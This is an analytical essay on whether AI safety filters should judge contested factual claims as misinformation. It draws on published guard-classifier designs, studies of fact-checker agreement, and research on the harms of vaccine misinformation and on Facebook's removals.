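# Should automated safety filters adjudicate contested factual claims?

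## What safety filters are and how some of them judge truth

A safety filter, or guard classifier, is a machine-learning model, separate from an AI chatbot, that labels text as allowed or not allowed. It reads what a user types, what the chatbot writes back, or both, and applies a written policy that its developers trained or instructed it to enforce. The policy lists forbidden kinds of content, usually with definitions. Most entries cover content such as weapons instructions, sexual abuse or encouragement of suicide. Some policies also list misinformation, and a filter that enforces that entry has to sort factual claims into true and false.

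A filter adjudicates a claim when it treats the claim as true or false and acts on that verdict. Few people object when a filter stops a chatbot from recommending bleach as a medicine. The harder cases are contested claims, meaning claims that competent, informed people disagree about or that the evidence does not yet settle.

Meta, NVIDIA, Alibaba and some smaller firms publish filters that anyone can download and build into a product. These filters are widely used. A small one from Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models, had more than 1.3 million downloads in a single month, according to its download page.

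### One message, from the user to the screen

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the virus that causes COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, and the product runs a filter with a misinformation category. The filter receives the question before the chatbot does and returns a score, which the product uses to decide whether to let the question through. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for one of Meta's filters, explains how this works when the filter is itself a language model. The filter writes its verdict as text, and developers take the probability of the first token (the first word or piece of a word) as the probability that the content is unsafe. They then set a threshold, the probability at which the filter acts. With a threshold of 0.5, a question that scores 0.2 goes through and one that scores 0.6 does not.

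Suppose the question goes through. The chatbot drafts an answer that weighs the evidence and concludes that a laboratory leak is somewhat more likely than not. The product sends the question and the draft to the filter together, and this time the score is 0.6. The product blocks the answer and shows the user a stock refusal instead. The user may not be told why. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, for example, names the violated category only if the operator's software requests it, and the operator doesn't have to pass that information on to the user.

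Some products check an answer while the chatbot is still producing it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version of Alibaba's filter that scores an answer token by token, so a product can cut it off partway.

An operator can check the question, the answer or both. Meta says on NVIDIA's page for Llama Guard 4, its 12-billion-parameter filter, that checking the question catches trouble early, while checking only the answer gives the chatbot a chance to respond safely to a bad question. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking questions cut violations by more than checking answers did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate by more. The choice matters for disputed facts because a filter that blocks the laboratory question blocks every possible answer to it, including one that argues against a leak.

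Filters have to do all this for every message, so many developers try to make them small and fast. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter with 0.3 billion parameters that takes between 26 and 73 milliseconds on one data-centre chip, depending on the length of the text. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes about 24 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The GLiGuard filter reads the category definitions and the text in a single pass and consults no outside source, so any information it has about the origin of a virus comes from its training.

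### Two kinds of mistake

A filter can mark acceptable content as violating, which is a false positive, or let violating content through, which is a false negative. Zaratiana and colleagues give an example of each from their own filter. When someone wondered whether to ask a woman on a date, the filter marked the message as sexual content. It also let through a request for a blog post with three reasons why anorexia is a healthy lifestyle.

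Moving the threshold trades one mistake for the other. A higher threshold means fewer false positives and more false negatives, and a lower one does the reverse. Cruz Filho and colleagues give each of their seven categories its own threshold, 0.5 by default, which an operator can change without retraining the filter. An operator with such a design could demand near-certainty before blocking medical advice and much less before blocking bomb instructions. Zaratiana and colleagues instead hold the threshold at 0.5 for every category. They also let a category label settle the matter alone. GLiGuard makes a general safe-or-unsafe judgment and a separate judgment on each kind of harm, and its default rule is

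verdict = unsafe, if the general judgment is "unsafe" **or** any harm category applies.

A question that passes the general check therefore still comes out unsafe if its misinformation score reaches 0.5.

Both definitions of error assume that somebody knows the right label, which is doubtful even for ordinary content. When Zaratiana and colleagues inspected GLiGuard's apparent errors, they concluded that a substantial share came from ambiguous or wrong labels in the benchmarks, the pre-labelled examples researchers use for scoring. One benchmark labelled a request to find a hit man as safe. For contested claims, even careful labelling won't produce labels that informed people agree on.

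### What a filter is not

A chatbot can also decline to answer without a filter. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two strategies for making chatbots safe. Developers can use human feedback or written principles to train the desired behavior into the chatbot's parameters, or they can add an outside classifier with predefined labels. If a trained chatbot calls the laboratory question unresolved, the user can read that answer and argue with it, which isn't possible when a filter blocks the answer. Many products use both strategies, and a refusal can look the same to the user whichever one produced it.

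Filtering a chatbot also differs from removing a post on a social network. A post has a human author, who has usually published it already and may notice its removal and complain. A chatbot filter acts in a private exchange before anyone has read the answer, and blocking the answer doesn't remove any person's own statement. Most historical evidence about policing disputed facts at scale comes from social networks, so these differences limit how far it applies to chatbot filters.

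A groundedness check, which is easy to mistake for a truth filter, tests whether an answer matches the documents that the operator supplied to the chatbot. If a pharmacy's chatbot works from a leaflet with a misprinted dose, an answer that repeats the misprint passes the check, and an answer that gives the correct dose fails it. An operator can run this check without taking a position on what is true, but filtering for misinformation requires taking one.

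### How published filters word their truth categories

Several filters follow a hazard list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The list has never had a general misinformation category, and it has moved further away from judging facts. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) listed 13 hazards, including Elections and Defamation, though the benchmark did not yet test either. By version 1.0, which *AILuminate* (2025) describes, the list had 12 hazards and Elections was no longer a separate category. Electoral matters are now grouped with medical, legal and financial ones under Specialized Advice, where the test is whether an answer carries a disclaimer. The guidance for human raters includes the instruction "do not evaluate for accuracy", so an answer that gives a polling date passes if it has a disclaimer and fails if it doesn't,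 whether or not the date is correct.

Defamation is the exception. An answer counts as defamation if it is "verifiably false" and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Raters are to accept damaging information that appears to be true, and even false information about someone who died at least 25 years ago.

Llama Guard 4 adopts the defamation wording but keeps a separate Elections category, which requires the filter to judge accuracy. The category covers "factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes", including the time, place and manner of voting. An election office can look up most of these facts. Even so, Meta cautions that defamation and elections may require up-to-date factual knowledge to evaluate fully, and it recommends more complex systems for uses that are highly sensitive to those hazards. Llama Guard's Specialized Advice category also requires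 factual judgment, though less obviously. It covers answers indicating that dangerous activities or objects are safe, and whether something is dangerous is a factual question that is sometimes disputed. None of these categories covers the laboratory question.

Other developers have also avoided filtering for misinformation in general. Cruz Filho and colleagues left elections and disinformation out of their filter because that part of the standard "remains unstable". Alibaba-AAIG's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) lists 28 risk categories but no general one for misinformation. It does include defamation, and its physical-health category mentions "unsafe and unverified medical advice". "Unverified" is broader than "false", since an unverified claim may be true.

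NVIDIA's filters are broader. The taxonomy in AEGIS2.0 includes a category called "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy". Ghosh and colleagues started with 12 core categories and a residual one called Other. Annotators who chose Other picked from a set of additional hazards or described the problem in their own words, and the researchers later standardized these entries into nine more categories, including this one. They wrote detailed rules for core categories such as violence, setting out what a chatbot should not do and what it can do, but the filter they rated best received only category names. They suspected that the underlying language model already had "enough world knowledge to understand the safety hazard from its topic". That is plausible for violence but a strange thing to rely on for misinformation, because a false claim and a true one can share a topic. The category's name doesn't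 even make falsity a condition, since it joins politics to misinformation and conspiracy with slashes.

NVIDIA's later *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* uses the same bare name for its nineteenth category. NVIDIA says Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a newer model that also reads images, uses the same taxonomy as its 8-billion-parameter content-safety model. The wording has not become more precise. A research taxonomy in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) is just as terse but usefully separates "False or Misleading Information" from "Material Harm by Misinformation". Under the first label, a claim can count as harmful content without hurting anyone.

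GLiGuard and Qwen3Guard do supply definitions. GLiGuard's misinformation category covers "demonstrably false claims presented as fact", and the definition expressly extends to health, science and elections. It asks for no harm beyond the falsity. Qwen3Guard files its version under "Politically Sensitive Topics" and sets more conditions. Somebody must deliberately create or spread false information; the information must concern government actions, historical events or public figures; it must be "demonstrably untrue"; and it must risk deceiving the public or harming society. Qwen's download page has the same wording as the technical report. Health and science do not appear in that definition, although another category, Unethical Acts, includes "misinformation regarding ethics", a phrase that the report leaves unexplained. (The filter also has a middle label, "controversial", but it marks disagreement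 about whether content is harmful, which is a different thing from disagreement about the facts.)

Under a strict reading of "demonstrably", GLiGuard's definition should exclude contested claims, because nobody can demonstrate that a claim is false when the evidence leaves it open. The chatbot's draft about the laboratory should therefore pass. In practice, the result depends on what the filter learned from its training examples, where the word has less influence. Zaratiana and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, assign harm categories to examples already labelled "unsafe"; every safe example automatically received the label "benign". The Qwen Team combined preliminary labels from several Qwen models by vote, with a small set of human-labelled examples as a reference. Neither account describes a separate step for distinguishing refuted claims from disputed ones. Qwen3Guard's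 requirement of deliberateness poses a further problem, because a filter has only the text, and an honest mistake can be worded identically to a lie.

In newer designs, the published wording is also only a default. *SingGuard* (2026) presents a filter that receives its policy at the moment of use, and its training data include cases where the same content gets different labels under different rules. YuFeng-XGuard also lets operators add or change categories at the moment of use. NVIDIA invites users of its *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* to "bring their own safety policy". With such a filter, the company that runs the chatbot can define misinformation as broadly or narrowly as it likes.

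### The argument for adjudication

Anyone who wants filters to adjudicate factual claims, and to block the ones that come out false, needs four premises:

1. Some false claims do serious harm.
2. A filter can tell which claims are false.
3. Someone has the standing to set the reference that the filter uses.
4. Blocking does better than milder measures, such as a warning or added context.

The argument works only if all four hold for the same claim. If the filter cannot distinguish true statements from false ones, it will block both, no matter how serious the harm. If it can, but a warning would protect people equally well, blocking denies the user an answer with no added benefit.

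The premises look solid for some claims. The blog post on the benefits of anorexia could contribute to a death. Doctors agree that the illness is dangerous, they are an obvious choice of reference, and a disclaimer at the foot of a persuasive article seems a weak remedy. The laboratory question is close to the opposite case. The second premise fails there because a filter cannot reliably pick out the false answer when the experts cannot.

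A polling date is an intermediate case. A wrong date can cause someone to miss the vote, and an election office clearly has the authority to say which date is right. But a filter can't check a date that the office set after the filter's training ended. A link to the office's website, which the MLCommons guidance accepts in electoral answers, may help the voter more than a refusal.

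## What makes a factual claim contested

A claim is contested if it divides competent, informed people or if the evidence leaves it open. The word "competent" is necessary because otherwise a single crank could make any fact contested by disputing it. Many of the claims that people fight over online don't meet this definition. Experts settled some of them long ago. In other cases, both sides accept the claim but disagree about what it implies or whether a policy was worthwhile. A filter with a single misinformation label treats all of these alike, so whoever writes its policy has to separate them first.

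### Kinds of dispute

People disagree publicly about whether 5G phone networks spread COVID-19, but experts agree that they don't, so the claim isn't contested, however many people believe it. Radio waves cannot carry a virus, and COVID-19 spread in countries that had no 5G network. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed about 80 claims during the pandemic, including this one, according to *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, an opinion by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

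Experts disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, and their disagreement is about evidence. *CoVer* (2026), which presents a method for automated fact-checking, calls this "evidence-level" conflict, meaning that documents about a single fact contradict one another.

Another entry on Meta's list, the claim that distancing "does not help" prevent the spread of COVID-19, is harder to classify. The Board cited it as an example of broad wording. If a speaker means that keeping away from infected people makes no difference, the claim is settled and false, because the virus passes between people who are near each other. If a speaker means that a two-metre rule did little in schools where pupils shared the same air all day, the claim is about the size of an effect in one setting, and epidemiologists have argued about such effects. Both speakers may write "distancing does not help",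 and a filter cannot tell from those words alone which claim is meant.

Some claims can't be settled with the evidence available, such as claims about what two politicians said in an unrecorded call or who will win an election next year. Experts agree that nobody knows whether these claims are true. But such a claim can quickly become checkable. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes a rumour that the rapper DMX took a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. The fact-checking site Snopes rated it "Unproven" on April 9, 2021, and PolitiFact, another fact-checker, rated it "False" three days later.

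A claim can also be true, or nearly true, and still mislead. As president, Donald Trump said he had won awards for environmental protection. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) explains that he had received a personal honour for giving away land in New York State where he had ended up not building a golf course. PolitiFact rated the statement half true, while *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker gave it four Pinocchios, its rating for "whoppers". The land and the award were real, but the two outlets differed over how much Trump had exaggerated them.

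"COVID-19 vaccines cause heart trouble" is misleading in a more dangerous way, because "heart trouble" could mean either heart attacks or myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. When Meta asked a public health authority whether the vaccines cause heart attacks, the authority replied that there was no evidence for it, but noted reported cases of myocarditis after vaccination, especially in male adolescents and young adults. Vaccination can in rare cases cause myocarditis, but as far as experts can tell, it doesn't cause heart attacks. The sentence is therefore correct on a narrow reading, but it misleads anyone who takes it to mean that the vaccines commonly damage hearts. A filter trained to block it as false may also block a doctor's accurate warning to a young man with chest pain.

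The claim that mandates "don't work" mixes fact with value. A vaccine mandate's effect on vaccination rates is a factual question, though often a hard one. But whether the mandate worked also depends on what the speaker wanted from it and which costs the speaker counts, such as lost jobs or public resentment, so two people with identical figures can give opposite answers. Meta permitted "COVID mandates don't work" under an exception for statements about politics. The exception depended on the subject of the statement, not on how certain the facts were, so Meta still removed a similarly worded statement about distancing.

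Only two of these kinds meet the definition of a contested claim: claims that divide experts and claims that no available evidence can confirm or refute. A truth that misleads does not qualify, because it is still true. A claim that mixes fact with value has to be separated into its factual and value parts, and the factual part may be settled, contested or too vague to check.

### The argument over fact-checking

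This sorting takes judgment, and critics doubt that professional fact-checkers can do it reliably. Their doubts also apply to filters, because a classifier has no dependable label to learn from if people who spend hours researching a claim cannot agree on how to label it.

The best-known attack on fact-checking came from Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*. They objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it were one, and that they rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. They thought both practices reflected a "naïve political epistemology", the unstated assumption that facts are unambiguous and so there can be no genuine political debate about them. A fact-checker who assumes this will mistake a politician's different interpretation of the facts for a lie.

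Compound statements remain a problem for fact-checkers. CoVer's example is a claim that correctly reports who said something but then draws a false causal conclusion from it. A single verdict has to cover both parts. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) notes that fact-checking organisations have never agreed on a common set of categories and that labels such as "half true" are ambiguous for such claims. Fact-checkers' stated practice on predictions is better than critics describe. A student fellow at RJI, a journalism institute, studied how fact-checkers choose claims and found that they rule out both predictions and opinions, although one conceded that many claims "have a flavor of opinion".

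In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler had repeated the selection effects they complained about by drawing examples from outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently. Amazeen also faulted them for never counting how common the bad practices were. The paper offers its own count, a study that found a high level of consistency among fact-checkers, and argues that fact-checkers have an important role as long as unambiguous deception continues.

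Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, replied to Amazeen that agreement among fact-checkers does not prove accuracy, since fact-checkers who share a political bias would also agree. He added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about the causes of political, social and economic events.

Uscinski is right about agreement between fact-checkers, but their disagreement is informative. When two careful checkers reach opposite verdicts on one sentence, either at least one of them is wrong or the sentence has no single meaning. In both cases, a filter has no reliable verdict to enforce. Amazeen and Uscinski also disagree less than their tone suggests. Amazeen defends checking unambiguous deception, while Uscinski's sharpest objections concern forecasts and causal claims. Someone could accept both positions,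 trusting fact-checkers on the 5G claim but doubting them on mandates.

### How often fact-checkers agree

Lim (2018) examined 1,503 fact-checks that PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker published between 2013 and 2016. Only 77 overlapped, and the two organisations agreed on 49, or 64%, according to *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025). Lee and colleagues report that Lim found the organisations agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but much less often on statements in the ambiguous range, particularly when politicians used ambiguous language.

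Lee and colleagues themselves reached a much more cheerful conclusion. They used software to match claims that Snopes and PolitiFact had both checked between January 2016 and August 2022, and found 749. The two sites gave identical ratings to 521 of them, or 70%. The researchers then read the other 228 by hand and sorted them by the reason for the difference:

| Reason for the difference | Cases |
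|---|---|
| Snopes uses finer labels, such as Scam or Satire | 98 |
| The two sites focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes checked too early and rated the claim Unproven | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The only contradiction concerned the politician Ben Carson, who had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked the claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes rated it Mostly True because it thought "anyone" referred to them, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because it thought the word could mean any American.

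Lim found frequent disagreement and Lee and colleagues found almost none, but their raw agreement rates were close, at 64% and 70%. Lelo's study of five Brazilian organisations during the 2022 elections, which Altuncu and colleagues also summarise, falls between them, with agreement on 97 of 142 overlapping fact-checks (68%). The first two studies reached different conclusions largely because Lee and colleagues chose not to count some differences as disagreement. The material also differed, since Lim compared statements by presidential candidates, who have reasons to be vague, whereas Snopes also covers internet rumours, many of which are plainly true or false.

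Lee and colleagues are certainly right to set aside the 57 mismatched pairs. That leaves 171 differing ratings among 692 claims, about a quarter. Many of these differences are harmless. For example, Snopes rated a rumour that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because office budgets had gone up. A filter would probably treat the two ratings alike. But the difference between Unproven and False, which Lee and colleagues also set aside, attributing it to timing, could decide whether a filter blocks an answer.

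Markowitz and colleagues compared how Lim's two organisations, PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*, rated Trump's statements as president. When both had graded how deceptive a statement was, their grades had a correlation of only 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match. They agreed almost perfectly on the statements that PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", its harshest grade. For half-truths, the number of Pinocchios the *Post* gave looked random. The researchers conclude that fact-checkers nearly always agree on whether a statement is true or false, even when they differ on degree. The data support this less firmly than the researchers suggest, because the *Post*'s database contained only statements it had judged false or misleading. Still, of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true, the *Post* had listed just one.

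All these comparisons are limited because fact-checkers choose what to check, and a claim is compared only if two organisations chose it. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites research showing that they look for claims that they can check and for which evidence is available. They also look for falsehoods. Across 39 organisations, only 8% of nearly 116,000 claims were rated true. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, answers whatever users send it, and when it gave a true-or-false answer about a post, the answer was "true" 51% of the time. Like Grok, a filter can't choose its claims. It has to process every message, including those a fact-checker would set aside as impossible to check.

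In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers each researched the same 207 articles, which Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking, and labelled each one true, misleading, false or "can't tell". All three gave the same label to 49% of the articles and three different labels to 9%. Fleiss' kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.38. The checkers' more detailed accuracy scores had a lower average correlation for political articles (0.56) than for the rest (0.69). Facebook had picked articles that were likely to be false or widely shared, so the sample doesn't resemble ordinary chatbot traffic. But the study comes closer to a filter's task than the other studies do, because the people judging the claims had not selected them.

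Some fact-checkers distrust one-word verdicts. In interviews for *Show Me the Work* (2025), several struggled to explain how they reached a final verdict, and one mentioned "instinct". The same person complained that labels "make reality much simpler than it is". Organisations such as Full Fact in Britain therefore publish verdicts of a sentence or more, but a filter that has to choose between allowing and blocking can't do that.

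### Unverified claims

A checker who finds no support for a claim has not thereby shown it to be false. A critic writing for AEI, the American Enterprise Institute, goes further and argues that "no evidence" is never a proper verdict, because nobody, human or AI, can search all existing information. That is too strong. A failed search counts against a claim to the extent that it would have succeeded if the claim were true. In terms of odds,

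odds after the search = odds before × P(finding nothing, if the claim is true) ÷ P(finding nothing, if the claim is false).

Suppose a search never finds support for a false claim. If it would find support for a true claim 95% of the time, finding nothing cuts the odds that the claim is true to a twentieth of what they were. Large safety-monitoring systems come near this rate for common side effects of a vaccine. If a search would find support for a true claim only 10% of the time, as might happen with a claim about a village mayor in the 1950s, the checker learns almost nothing from finding nothing, because the odds fall only to nine-tenths of their earlier value.

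Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, show how often this happens. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. It started with the engineer Vannevar Bush and followed links from each article to new subjects, which became more obscure the further it got from Bush. The researchers then used another language model to check individual claims from a sample of the articles against Wikipedia or selected websites and label each one supported, refuted or insufficient.

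| Links from the first article | Subjects covered by Wikipedia | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The share of claims that could not be verified grew more than tenfold, while the share refuted never exceeded 2%. Six links out, a filter that treated "not verified" as "false" would have blocked 44 of every 100 claims, though the audit had refuted only one of them. In one article, on the annual meeting of a computational linguistics association, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and neither supported nor refuted the other six. When the researchers checked the wider set of websites, they found support for five of those six.

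The audit cannot establish Saeed and Razniewski's inference that the model "is not asserting more falsehoods" as subjects become rarer. A model may well invent more when it writes about an obscure subject, and a checker would fail to refute exactly those inventions. Elsewhere they concede that the evidence cannot distinguish rare knowledge from plausible hallucination. The unverifiable claims are therefore an unknown mix of true and false ones, and a category that bans "unverified" medical advice, like the one in Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, bans both.

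Some automated fact-checkers have separate verdicts for conflicting evidence and insufficient evidence. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) has four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information and conflicting evidence. It accepts "refuted" only if its language model has identified, with confidence of 0.6 or higher, at least one passage that contradicts the claim. If some passages support the claim and others contradict it, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence". The system changes any verdict that breaks these rules to "not enough information".

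If the only labels are true and false, how a contested claim is labeled depends on the default. In *NewsBench*, a test of how well chatbots handle news, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) told their expert raters to mark a claim false only when clear evidence contradicted it. Everything else counted as true, including claims on which people legitimately disagree. This is an odd way to describe the world, because two opposing claims could both count as true, but it is a sensible rule for deciding what to block, since it lets contested claims through.

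### A test for policy writers

Before allowing a filter to treat a claim as false, a policy writer could ask four questions about it.

1. Does the claim have one meaning, specific enough to check? If it has several parts, each part needs its own test.
2. Would people who accepted all the same measurements agree on the answer? If not, they are disagreeing about values.
3. Does evidence contradict the claim? A failed search counts only if it would probably have found something had the claim been true.
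4. Would several specialists, working separately, all call the claim false?

The filter may adjudicate a claim only if the answer to every question is yes. The 5G claim passes. "Distancing does not help" fails the first question until somebody specifies the kind of distancing and the setting. "Mandates don't work" fails the second. "Heart trouble" has to be split into two claims. The one about heart attacks passes, and the one about rare myocarditis fails the third question, as any true statement should. The laboratory claim fails the fourth.

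The test fails when applied to myocarditis in January 2021, before health agencies had linked the condition to the vaccines. The claim "COVID-19 vaccines can cause heart inflammation in young men" was unambiguous and involved no values. Trials with tens of thousands of volunteers had not revealed the problem, and specialists would probably have dismissed the claim. But if a side effect affects one person in 20,000, a trial with 20,000 vaccinated people has a (1 − 1/20,000)^20,000, or about 37%, chance of including no cases. Even one or two cases would have been hard to distinguish from heart inflammation that occurs without vaccination.

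A careful writer might have noticed that the trials were too small to rule out a rare effect, and so answered no to the third question. But the same objection applies to any claimed rare side effect, including those that don't exist. A policy that exempted all such claims would let through a large share of the vaccine rumours it was meant to stop.

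## Falsity, harm and the case for blocking

Defenders of filtering think exempting every uncertain claim sometimes does too much harm. Their case is strongest where a false answer can injure someone before anyone can correct it.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia, and the chatbot wrongly answers that it is. The mixture gives off toxic gas almost at once. The traditional remedy for a false statement is a true one, but a correction takes time and requires other people to see the false statement. A stranger may reply to a social network post to warn that its advice is dangerous. Only the user sees the chatbot's answer, so a filter that checks it first may be the last chance to catch the mistake.

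The company is also more directly responsible than a social network, because its own product generated the text and no other author can answer for it. The company built the product, earns money from it and knows that it sometimes produces confident-sounding falsehoods, so it can hardly disown the foreseeable consequences. But the company is responsible for withholding an accurate warning as well as for calling a dangerous mixture safe.

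Nobody competent disputes that mixing bleach and ammonia produces toxic gas. To extend the argument for blocking to contested claims, its defenders need evidence that false claims do serious harm more generally. Much of the relevant research concerns COVID-19 vaccines.

### Experiments on vaccine falsehoods

*Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial run in Britain and the United States in September 2020. Some participants saw misinformation that had recently circulated online, and others saw factual information. Among people who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, misinformation reduced that intention by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States, relative to factual information, with uncertainty ranges of about 4 to 9 points. Misinformation that sounded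 scientific was more strongly associated with a decline. This is a concern with chatbots, because they tend to write their errors in the same measured prose as everything else.

People were randomly assigned what they saw, so the gap can't simply reflect wary people seeking out material that encouraged wariness. But the comparison slightly overstates the benefit of blocking, because it contrasts a falsehood with accurate information. When a filter blocks an answer, the user gets a refusal and may learn nothing.

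Other experiments have found smaller effects. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which no single true or false item about vaccination significantly changed people's willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), reviews this literature and concludes that the average effect on intentions is small. It also cites a study of Twitter in early 2021, in which the amount of vaccine misinformation shared by users in an American county predicted changes in vaccine hesitancy there two to six days later. This suggests an effect, but something else, such as an alarming local news story, could have caused both.

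A small average effect can still matter, because one percentage point of the roughly 250 million adults in the United States is 2.5 million people. But most of these experiments measured what people said they intended to do, usually minutes after reading something, and many intentions fade or change before people reach a clinic.

### True stories that did more damage

The total harm from a claim depends on how many people see it and how persuasive it is. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated both in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*. They measured persuasion in experiments with 18,725 participants, then used crowdsourcing and machine learning to extend the results to 13,206 links that had circulated on Facebook. Finally, they accounted for how often users had seen each link.

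The researchers compared stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false with unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines. Flagged stories lowered Facebook users' intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points, while unflagged sceptical stories lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. A flagged story had a larger effect per view, but few people saw one. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where two of the researchers worked, flagged items received only 0.3% of 2.7 billion views. It also reports an exploratory estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical content.

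More than 50 million Facebook users saw a *Chicago Tribune* article headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", which added that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was investigating why, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. That is over six times the views of all the flagged stories combined, so the flagged stories would have needed, on average, more than six times the article's effect per view to match its total effect.

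The headline was accurate, but it misled readers who took the order of events as evidence of a cause. In a population where 1% of people die each year, about 3,800 out of every 10 million will die in any fortnight, whether or not they have just had an injection. A newspaper that reports one such death without that background can frighten people even if everything it prints is true.

A filter using GLiGuard's definition, "demonstrably false claims presented as fact", would let the *Tribune* story through. If fact-checkers' flags captured every falsehood on Facebook, a perfect filter for false claims would have prevented only 0.05 of the combined 2.33 points, or about 2% of the harm. Meta's pandemic policy could not have applied to such stories either, because it required that a claim be both false and likely to contribute to imminent physical harm.

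The true share is probably higher than 2%, since fact-checkers can't check everything and some unflagged stories must have contained falsehoods. Flagged stories might also have drawn larger audiences if Facebook hadn't been removing and demoting vaccine misinformation at the time. The estimates assume that people scrolling through Facebook respond as participants did in an experiment. Still, only a very large error would close a 46-fold gap.

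An operator could try to prevent the rest of the harm by blocking misleading claims as well as false ones. The filter would then have to block accurate reports of deaths and illnesses after vaccination, because those reports caused that harm. Early reports of myocarditis looked much like the *Tribune* article. In both, a healthy person fell ill after receiving a vaccine, and doctors were trying to find out why.

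### Whether removals lowered engagement

Blocking a seriously harmful falsehood can prevent little of the harm if people find the same claim elsewhere. Facebook's removal of antivaccine content provided a test. On November 18, 2020, the company removed one of its largest antivaccine pages. In December it announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and in February 2021 it extended the policy to vaccines in general.

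Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, followed 206 antivaccine and 110 provaccine pages and groups. Only administrators can post on a page, while any member can post in a group. The researchers used data from the year before the removals to project how many posts pages and groups would each have produced without them, and how much engagement (likes, comments, shares and other reactions) those posts would have drawn. They then compared the projections with the actual figures up to February 2022.

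| | Posts, as a share of the projection | Engagement, as a share of the projection (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Antivaccine pages | 49% | 73% (28–190%) |
| Antivaccine groups | 32% | 133% (105–169%) |
| Provaccine pages | 72% | 78% (69–88%) |
| Provaccine groups | 115% | 109% (97–123%) |

Antivaccine posts fell far below the projection, but engagement did not clearly fall with them. The estimate for pages is imprecise, with an interval running from a drop of almost three-quarters to a near doubling. The groups provide better evidence. Engagement there exceeded the projection, although the increase was not significantly larger than in provaccine groups, of which the sample contained only eight. The first COVID-19 vaccines also arrived just as Facebook's removals began, and public interest in vaccines would have surged anyway. Engagement may have been even higher without the removals.

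The content that remained also changed. On antivaccine pages, the odds that a post alleged severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines rose to 1.41 times the projection. Broniatowski and colleagues suggest that page administrators turned to claims that Facebook's policies did not yet cover. Links to less moderated sites such as Rumble, BitChute and Gab became about three times as common. The researchers' simulation matched events best when they assumed that removals moved people to the surviving pages and groups without reducing their demand for antivaccine material. Facebook's removals also affected provaccine pages and groups. By the end of the study, 15 of these had disappeared, along with 65 antivaccine ones.

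These results concern public pages and groups whose followers had often chosen to be there. Someone determined to read that vaccines are deadly can turn to a search engine or another chatbot if one refuses. The person with the cleaning bucket wants a correct answer, would be misled only by accident, and may well stop there if the chatbot declines to help. Blocking is therefore likely to protect accidental victims better than committed believers.

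### The dispute over scale

Researchers disagree about how much harm online misinformation does overall. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that commentators greatly exaggerate how much of it people see. Less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019, according to one study they cite. Large totals can also mislead. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

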